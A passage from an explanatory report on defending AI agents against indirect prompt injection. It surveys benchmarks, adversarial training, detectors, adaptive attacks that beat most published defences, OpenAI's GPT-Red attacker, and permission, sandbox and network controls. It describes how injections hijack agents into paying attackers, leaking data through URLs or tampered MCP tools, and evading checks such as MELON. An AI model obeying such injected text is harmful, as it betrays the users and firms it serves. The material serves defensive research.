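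Chaowei Xiao co-wrote the position paper, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, so the three don't independently confirm each other. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from a different group and supports the same conclusion. A public competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also supports it. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A firm that uses a robust model will therefore learn little from attacks others developed against a weak one.

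Researchers have also begun to vary the attacker's goal, as in the parameter-poisoning tests. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) is a benchmark of injections whose goals are close to the user's task. *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection tests from existing agent benchmarks, which could save researchers from writing every task by hand.

A firm's tests should reflect how its employees phrase their requests. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user had left open. An employee might give the office assistant the supplier, the amount and the account number, ask it to pay the attached invoice, or tell it to do whatever the supplier's email asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on requests like the last, where the user names no action and the content the assistant reads determines what it does. People make such requests because it saves them time, so a test with only precise requests would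 miss the conditions in which the assistant is easiest to hijack.

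## Training models to resist and filtering what they read

A firm whose office assistant does badly in testing can switch to a model that resists injections better, or add software that screens what the model reads. Either change leaves the assistant with all its tools. But both defenses usually depend on a model correctly judging text that an attacker wrote, and the attacker can keep rewriting it until the model misjudges it.

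### Training the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with tool results last. The model practises on conversations in which instructions conflict, such as one where a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to make a payment. The developer rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source.

This training produces a habit, which is weaker than a rule that software enforces. Ye and colleagues found that style can override a role label, which suggests one way the habit can fail. OpenAI trained such a ranking into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a persistent automated attack on that model and hijacked it in 37 of 40 test tasks.

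Developers can also fine-tune a model on attacks, which means training it further on examples of them. In its simplest form, this has three steps:

1. Record what the model does on a set of tasks when the data is clean.
2. Insert an injected instruction into the data for each task.
3. Train the model to do the same as before, despite the injection.

StruQ, a well-known defence, works roughly like this and also puts special separators between instructions and data. Meta SecAlign instead trains a model on pairs of answers, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, so that the model learns to prefer the first. In a third method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts the user's task and earns a reward only if it finishes without carrying out the attacker's.

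This training can make a model worse at its job. In one experiment by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of normal tasks before the three training steps above and 15.5% after them. The researchers suspect that such models learn to give up whenever the data contains anything phrased as a command. A model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, but the office assistant still has to pay the supplier whose email contains an injection.

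### Marking text and repeating the request

Deployers who can't retrain a model can change its prompt. Spotlighting puts delimiters around outside text and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. Prompt repetition, also called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction the model reads is the user's. Both are easy to add and work with any model. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

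He and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, against five fixed attacks from earlier research. On average, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time with no defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with repetition. Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of an attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat (45.7%, compared with 46.2% with no defence).

### Detectors and parsers

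A detector is a separate, usually small model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the agent uses it. Developers train it on harmless text and known attacks. According to WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026), the detector PIGuard came first in a large experiment by Mozilla AI on open-source guardrails.

Detectors can stop many familiar attacks, but they tend to discard useful data along with the attack. In He and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, PIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. The share of attacked runs in which the agent finished the user's task also fell, from 44.5% to 33.8%, because the detector discards a whole tool result when it flags any part of it. If the office assistant's mail search returns ten messages and one contains an injection, the assistant may lose all ten.

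*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system that tries to give an agent only the data it needs from each tool result. Before each tool call, a language model specifies what data the call should return, in what format and within what limits. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fits, and the agent never receives the full result. If the agent looked up a colleague's email address, for example, it would receive the address but not the comments field, where an attacker could have left instructions.

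This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email it has to summarise. For those cases, a second module shows the passage to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module rejects the passage or has the model remove the part that prompted the call. With both modules, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on average across three models and three fixed attack wordings from AgentDojo.

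Yu and colleagues argue that injected instructions can't meet the format requirements. That may be true of a sentence, but a false bank account number would meet them. The parser would extract the number from a forged invoice and pass it to the office assistant as clean data. The models that extract and check the data also read the attacker's text, and Yu and colleagues didn't test attacks written to target those models.

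### Checks that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel tests whether outside text can distract a model from its instructions. It gives a language model a secret word, tells it to repeat the word and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, so Data Sentinel flags the text.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's task with a request to summarise the tool results from the first run. Writing a summary doesn't require sending a payment, so a payment call that appears in both runs probably came from text in those results.

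Both checks work best if the attacker doesn't know about them. An attacker who knows that MELON prompts the agent for a summary can write an instruction that takes effect only when the agent is doing something else.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Most of these defences looked excellent when their designers published them, often with attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of them with far more effort. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All their attacks follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, selecting the most promising attempts and using those to write new ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

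- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording bring it closer to obeying. They need full access to the model, and the researchers still consider them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. It gets five tries per session, with the target's response and a score after each, and the researchers update it after comparing many sessions.
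- Search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the better ones. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The researchers allowed up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

The team chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, using search and human attackers. The table gives the search results for seven of these defences added to two models. "Fixed attack" is a standard wording that comes with AgentDojo.

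| Defence | Normal tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt repetition | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
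| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting and prompt repetition let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but search raised this to over 95%. The 1% overstates how much spotlighting helps, because it was measured on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained against injections that let through only 5% without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack.

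Meta SecAlign's paper reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the rate rose to 96% when the team searched for attacks that would work. It was the eighth defence tested this way, and the result shows how little protection training on a prepared set of attacks can give. StruQ, which also relies on such training, failed in every case the team tried, often because the attack imitated a message from the system's developer.

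Of the four detectors, PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but search still got past it in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other three let through 90% or more. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires staff to log each rescheduled meeting in a certain way. A detector strict enough to catch such notes would also block a lot of genuine mail. The Protect AI Detector and PIGuard already each reduced the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

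The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B without a description of how the defence works. Given a description, it soon found a way to make an instruction depend on the agent's current task, and succeeded in 95% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model perform a different task from the one assigned, for instance sorting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. The attack redefined the model's task rather than telling the model to drop it, and the model still repeated the secret word.

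The remaining two defences target jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimised passage to the prompt, failed against 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed against all of them.

The standard attack wording never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a firm that tested only that wording would have given the model a perfect score. But attacks found by search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence. They succeeded less often against some of the defended versions, including 47% of the time against spotlighting. That difference may not be real, because the researchers say results vary a lot between runs of the search, so it doesn't necessarily contradict their conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that more attempts would break GPT-5 Mini too.

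As a group, people did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

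These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the office assistant would lack. They learned the result of every attempt, and the search against detectors also received the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether a defence can be beaten, not how hard that is. But a real attacker can get some of the same help by downloading an open detector and practising on a private copy. The search also needed few attempts, typically 14 queries when it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting.

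Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a wider defence, because they are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most of the injections that researchers have found on public web pages are this simple, so a detector could protect the office assistant from many of them. But it shouldn't be relied on to keep a determined criminal out of the bank account.

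### When more attacks make a worse defence

Nasr and colleagues don't reject training entirely. They note that in earlier research on image classifiers, training gave real protection only when the developer kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used. The choice of training attacks therefore matters, and He and colleagues have some evidence that collecting as many as possible is a poor approach.

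They began with two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. They ran both against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

The team used reinforcement learning to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One attack was fixed, and the other two rewrote their injections for up to about 250 attempts per task. Counting only the most successful of the three attacks, injections succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

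The team repeated the comparison with a second model and with the simpler kind of training, in which a model copies its own behaviour on clean data. They added a third collection from their own system, PIPETTE. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, copying | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B, copying |
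|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| PISmith | 19 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| PIPETTE | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best results, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He and colleagues think PISmith's collection was repetitive. Once an attack program finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating it on task after task. A model trained on thousands of examples of one technique learns to resist it but remains vulnerable to others.

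Both older programs include measures to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their program satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To compare techniques instead, He and colleagues do the following:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes, without the details of the task, how it diverts the agent.
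2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. An algorithm finds a short list of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce the descriptions. It minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where X holds the descriptions, D the basic techniques, and Γ how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reproductions. The second penalises using many techniques at once.
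4. For a new injection, the program picks out the closest techniques on the list, and a language model grades how fully they explain the injection. The result is a score, E, from 0 (a new technique) to 1 (nothing new).

The team used this score to measure how well each collection covered the fixed attack from the test. The score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's injections on Qwen3-4B and stopped rising after the early rounds for PISmith's. It reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE's.

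PIPETTE adds the score to the attacker's reward. Besides the usual reward for a successful attack, the attacker earns

S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a familiar technique has E close to 1 and earns almost no bonus, and nonsense earns none because it doesn't work. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of techniques at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't profit by going back to an earlier trick.

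The repeated-technique explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the collections also differ in size and in how the programs sampled them. A language model did the grading, and the sample is small. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. The other three are one or two tasks out of 40, including the one where PISmith's collection gave the better result. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The counts therefore compare defences on known weak spots and don't estimate how often an agent would fail in normal use.

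### How PIPETTE trains the agent

PIPETTE also changes the training itself, to avoid producing an agent that gives up too easily. It teaches the agent, before acting, to look for any instruction in the latest tool result and then check whether each planned tool call serves something the user requested. The agent may use outside text as data for a task, but may not start a new task because that text tells it to.

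Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole task, so an agent that obeys the attacker gets the same zero as one that ignores the attacker but stops too early. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token. It compares the probability the model gives that token after a warning to ignore the injection with the probability after an order to obey it:

log [ p(token, told to ignore) / p(token, told to obey) ]

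If the ratio is positive, the token is more typical of a safe response, and training makes it more likely. The developer can do this only in training, where the exact injection is known.

After the full process, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of normal tasks, compared with 61.9% before any training. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The next table shows how many of the 40 hard tasks the two rewriting attacks, TAP and GENETIC, hijacked. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites and drops the weak branches. GENETIC breeds new attacks from a varied pool.

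| Model | Defence | TAP | GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Ranking by source | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Ranking by source and PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

The fall from 37 tasks to 4 on GPT-OSS-20B is the most impressive result, because the same attack was clearly strong enough to break that model without PIPETTE. The Llama results are much weaker evidence, because GENETIC hijacked even the unprotected model only 7 times. It hijacked Meta SecAlign 5 times in 40, while Nasr and colleagues' search broke a larger version in 96% of cases.

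The difference in attackers probably explains part of the gap. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks, while He and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters. The smaller model's attacks adapted to the agent's responses, but it had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. Nobody has yet shown how PIPETTE would do against an attacker who has read the paper and has a large budget. The test also had only 40 tasks. With 4 failures, the true failure rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

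### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried a similar idea with far more computing power. In 2025 it was already using reinforcement learning to attack its Atlas browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced an attacking model that it keeps for internal use (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

GPT-Red learns by self-play, attacking a varied group of defending models that train at the same time. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. This resembles the training that worked for image classifiers. PIPETTE, by contrast, collects its attacks against a model that doesn't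 change and trains the defender afterwards.

OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its products. The paper *GPT-Red* (2026) attributes the gains to increasing the attacker's search time per attack, its self-play training and the number of training environments together. It also says that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and attacks spread over several messages.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public indirect injection test, using scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. It also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for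 the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

The evidence on the defending side is more mixed, and much of it comes from OpenAI's own tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives the company's main figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it trained this way:

- It fails on 0.05% of attempts with GPT-Red's own direct injections.
- It fails a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier on the company's hardest test of direct injection.
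- A technique called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which had fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, now works less than 10% of the time.
- Its general ability and its rate of needless refusals stayed the same.

The 0.05% measures the model's resistance to the attacker it trained against, which is the easiest test for it to pass. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of what OpenAI calls "stronger" injections still succeed. On a test that Anthropic helped build, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than the older GPT-5.5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against the new model and 20.8% against the old one, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

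OpenAI's sixfold improvement was on a test of direct injection, while Anthropic's test, which showed almost no improvement, uses indirect injection. That difference may explain the gap. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, so the comparison it published may reflect its interests. But one would also expect the same gap if GPT-Red had found many versions of some techniques and missed others, which is the problem He and colleagues describe. A firm choosing a model for an assistant that reads strangers' mail should give more weight to the indirect test.

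### Where models stood in July 2026

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The results vary so much with the number of attack attempts and the type of agent that a single percentage means little.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
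| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's card, agent that operates a screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's card, coding agent against Gray Swan's adaptive tool | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joint benchmark of indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joint benchmark of indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Joint benchmark of indirect injection | 15 | 16.5% |
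| GPT-5.6 Sol | Joint benchmark of indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported its results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI developed the joint benchmark. According to TechFeed, it covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a screen, and draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

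Only results from the same test can be compared. On the joint benchmark, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model at 15 attempts, less than half that of Opus 4.8. Opus 5's failures seem to cluster in certain cases. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured figure is 2.0%.

Anthropic reports an even better result for agents that use a web browser. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Solved" is too strong, because even if the scenarios were a fair sample, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. The joint benchmark's 2.0% comes from a ready-made collection of 1,130 attacks, so it doesn't show what someone could do by working for weeks on Opus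 5 alone. Nobody has published an attack on Opus 5 as thorough as the one Nasr and colleagues carried out on the models of 2025.

The type of agent can matter more than the model. The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 applies to an agent that operates a screen. VentureBeat reports that the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A firm should therefore look for results on the model version it runs, from tests that best match its own use. For the office assistant, that means tests in which the agent reads mail and has tools that send messages or move money.

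Some of the cards also report results with Anthropic's safeguards added around the model. On single attempts against the Opus 4.8 coding agent, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. With 200 attempts against the Opus 4.6 screen agent, they cut it only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and tasks differ, but the results fit what Nasr and colleagues found about detectors. Extra filters stop many first attempts but help much less against someone who keeps trying.

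OpenAI calls resistance to prompt injection a "hard, open problem" and treats training as one of several layers of defense, even though it has a commercial interest in sounding confident.

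## Limiting permissions, credentials and network access

Some controls keep working after an attacker has misled the model, because ordinary software applies them to every tool call and nothing in the context can switch them off. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection does little in a tightly isolated agent with narrow tools, but the same injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent can reach the whole file system and stored passwords. A deployer would usually start with the tools, then move on to the credentials behind them, the machines and networks the agent uses, and the suppliers of any outside tools.

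### Fewer tools, with fewer choices

The simplest control is to remove a tool. Most of the firm's employees never pay an invoice, so the harness can include the payment tool only in sessions for people in accounts. An injection in a salesperson's session might still make the model output a payment call, but the harness would have no payment tool to run.

Deployers often give AI agents more access than their jobs require. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six national cyber-security agencies, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the firm's computers for that purpose. A dishonest employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.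 An agent whose only tool installs a named patch from an approved list could not have deleted the logs.

The tools that remain usually accept too much. The office assistant's payment tool takes an account number and an amount, and both can come from a stranger's email. The firm could replace it with a tool that takes only an invoice number. Ordinary software would then look up the supplier's account in the firm's records, compare the amount with the purchase order and refuse to pay the same invoice twice. A forged email could still convince the model that the supplier had changed banks, but the model would have no way to pass on the new account number. (This works only if the assistant can't edit the supplier records. If it can, an attacker needs two calls instead of one.)

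The firm could narrow the other tools in the same way:

| Tool | What the model can specify now | What it could specify after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | Any account and amount | The number of an invoice that matches an order |
| Send mail | Any recipient and content | A recipient on the firm's approved list, and plain text |
| Read shared files | Any file on the drive | A file that the employee can open |
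| Fetch web pages | Any address | An address that is already public |

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends checking every argument's format, size and range before a tool runs, and whether the argument makes sense where the tool will use it. In its example, an attacker targets a mathematics tool. The sums and answers look normal, but another argument makes the tool read or write files.

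### Using the employee's own rights

The file tool's service account can open payroll files, so a temp who asks about warehouse overtime gets an answer drawn from files the temp isn't allowed to open. The firm can fix this by having the harness open files with the employee's own login. The drive's usual sharing rules then block the temp from opening the payroll files.

That stops the temp, but not a stranger whose email reaches someone with more rights. When a payroll clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the session can open payroll, and an injection in the mail can use that access. The assistant should therefore never have more rights than the employee, and it will usually need far fewer for the task at hand. GitHub's MCP server had too much access and could leak private projects. According to the NSA, users gave it blanket permission to act for them, so its tools could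 read and write in all their projects.

The harness also has to check permissions at every call. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions once, when it starts, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. At the invented firm, an employee who moves out of accounts at noon should lose access to the payment tool at the next call, even in a session that began that morning.

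MCP leaves most of this to the deployer. The NSA notes that the protocol doesn't define how to tie a session to a person, and that many implementations have no login. Existing login standards don't fit agents well either. The Frontier Model Forum says these standards rely on each request coming from a single known person or program, but the office assistant's requests involve both an employee and an agent. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing any agent that isn't in a central register. A firm can check both identities by having each payment request name the assistant and the employee, and allowing it only if both have permission.

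### Credentials that expire

A program hidden in an attachment might find the firm's bank login on the assistant's computer. If the login is a password, an attacker can use it until someone changes it. A token (a credential that a program presents instead of a password) could last ten minutes and cover one payment, so an attacker would gain much less by stealing it. The setup is safer still if the harness holds the token and adds it to the request, so that neither the model nor any program it runs ever has it.

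MCP leaves most of this to each developer too. According to NSA, its core specification doesn't require tokens to expire and sets no rules for withdrawing them or limiting their reuse. It also doesn't ensure that a repeated request has no further effect. Someone who captured a valid payment message might therefore be able to resend it and make the firm pay twice. NSA recommends that each message include an expiry time and data that lets the recipient recognise a repeat.

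A short-lived token, such as one that expires after ten minutes, limits what a thief can do with it later, but a misled assistant can still misuse it within a second, before it expires.

### Permissions for a single task

A firm can take this further by granting permissions for one task and withdrawing them afterwards. A payment might go like this:

1. An employee in accounts asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier.
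2. Before the assistant reads any mail, software lets the session search for messages from that supplier and make one payment to it.
3. The assistant finds the invoice and pays it.
4. The software withdraws both permissions.

The permissions have to be settled in step 2, before any outside text arrives. If the model could request more permissions after reading the invoice, the invoice could influence the request. The six agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges. They would also forbid agents to pass privileges to other agents without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and is recorded.

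Recurring work is the main difficulty with permissions that expire. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. The agent saves little effort if the employee has to grant permission every morning, but if software renews the permission automatically, it is effectively permanent. A narrow standing permission seems a reasonable compromise. The calendar job could read one day's mail and write to the employee's own calendar, but not send anything. An attacker could still add a false meeting, but couldn't use that job to steal the mailbox.

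Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what the assistant has already read. If it opens a payroll file and then loses access to the drive, the salaries are still in its context and it could put them in the next email. To prevent that, the firm would also have to end the session. The Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of temporary permission among its open research questions. It calls the approach possibly promising but cites no test of how well it works.

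### Isolating programs and filtering traffic

Code that the assistant runs can bypass the assistant's tools, so the code needs its own limits, which the operating system can enforce. The NSA names AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, which restrict the files a program can open or the requests it can make of the operating system. For the office assistant's program-running tool, the firm could create a temporary virtual machine for each job, containing only the attachment, with no network connection, and delete it when the program finished. If an email then ran as code, as the one Salt Labs sent to Manus did, that code could not reach a bank login or send data anywhere.

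The assistant needs a network connection for mail and web pages. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, with a list of permitted addresses and how the assistant may use each one. For example, a rule might let the assistant download train times from a site but not upload anything to it. The proxy should refuse everything else by default. The firm also has to control DNS lookups, since they can carry data out.

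A firm's proxy can filter only traffic that passes through the firm's network. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search a user's mail and the web. Hidden white text in an email contained instructions for the agent to find the employee's name and address in the inbox, then open a URL that led to the attacker. The researchers said the attack left no network-level evidence and would be nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. Presumably OpenAI's servers made the request, so it never passed through the customer's network. A firm that uses a hosted agent has to rely on the provider to limit such requests.

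### Logged-out browsing and public addresses

Browsing agents can leak data in two ways that need different controls. An agent that uses an employee's browser may be able to read any site where the employee is logged in. An agent that holds private data can leak it by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

Logged-out browsing limits the agent's access to the employee's accounts. In this mode, OpenAI's browser agent doesn't use existing cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a logged-in user. It also can't log in to an account without the user's specific approval, according to wording Willison quotes. An injected instruction on a web page therefore can't make the agent read the employee's online bank statements or post from their accounts. OpenAI recommends the mode whenever a task doesn't need an account, and otherwise suggests limiting which sites the agent logs in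 to. Its security chief, whom Willison also quotes, thought logged-in browsing was best kept for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites".

Logged-out browsing doesn't stop an agent from sending out data it got elsewhere. The office assistant's web tool has no login, but it can still send out the contents of the mailbox or the drive by including them in a web address it requests.

A list of trusted sites is the obvious remedy, but it leaves gaps. A trusted site may redirect visitors to another one, and a check that looks only at the first address won't notice. Or the trusted site may itself pass data on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that looks at the exact address instead of the site:

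1. A crawler, which works like a search engine's, records addresses that it finds on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to fetch a page or image automatically, software checks whether the exact address is in the crawler's index.
3. If it is, the agent may load it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

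An address that contains the firm's customer list won't be in the index, because no public page has linked to it. The rule doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack or on who owns the site. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that OpenAI extends the check to the agent's searches and bookmarks in some products, and may show the user the information that would be sent.

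This is a strong control on one kind of leak, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out some gaps. The choice of which public page to visit can leak a little information, and even a yes or no can matter if it reveals whether the firm has accepted a bid. Storing pages for a few minutes, or refusing to fetch the same address twice in a session, would make this harder but would not prevent it.

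The rule also protects only products that use it. Embrace The Red's author reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added an initial check that December, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it at first. OpenAI says the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. A page at a public address can still contain an injection.

### Admitting tools from other suppliers

The limits above depend on the tools doing what the firm thinks they do. The six agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, and regularly checking that each is still secure. According to Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer directories of vetted tools, and firms can test tools from outside the directory in a sandbox before giving them real data.

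A supplier can change a tool after the firm has approved it. NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description made the agent hand over the user's messages. NSA says a server can often change what it does, or what data it uses, without further approval.

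A firm can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and code when it approves them, then having the harness refuse any tool whose fingerprint has changed. This would have kept users of the early postmark-mcp versions from receiving the backdoor unnoticed. The firm can't fingerprint code on a supplier's server, because it sees only the tool's description and results. This is one reason the NSA advises running MCP servers locally when they handle private data.

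Some systems look up tools by name in public registries as well as among the firm's own tools, so an attacker can publish a tool with the same name as one of the firm's and have the system load that instead. The approved list should therefore identify each tool by publisher and version as well as name. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

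Keeping the list of approved servers current takes work. Many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, according to the project's own documentation, which NSA cites. NSA also recommends scanning the firm's network for MCP servers that employees have installed without permission, since the list covers only tools that someone submitted for approval.

### What happens to the 12 leak paths

The office assistant began with 12 ways for a stranger's text to send out private data, six through the web tool and six through mail. If the web tool can fetch only addresses that are already public, the assistant can no longer put a file or an email in the address. That closes the six web paths, apart from the small leak through the choice of page. (Removing the tool altogether would close eight.)

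The other six paths end in an email. If the mail tool accepts only recipients on an approved list, a stranger can still get an instruction into the context, but the assistant can't email the results to them. Someone other than the assistant has to maintain the list. The list can't automatically include everyone who has written to the firm, because a stranger could then join it by sending an email.

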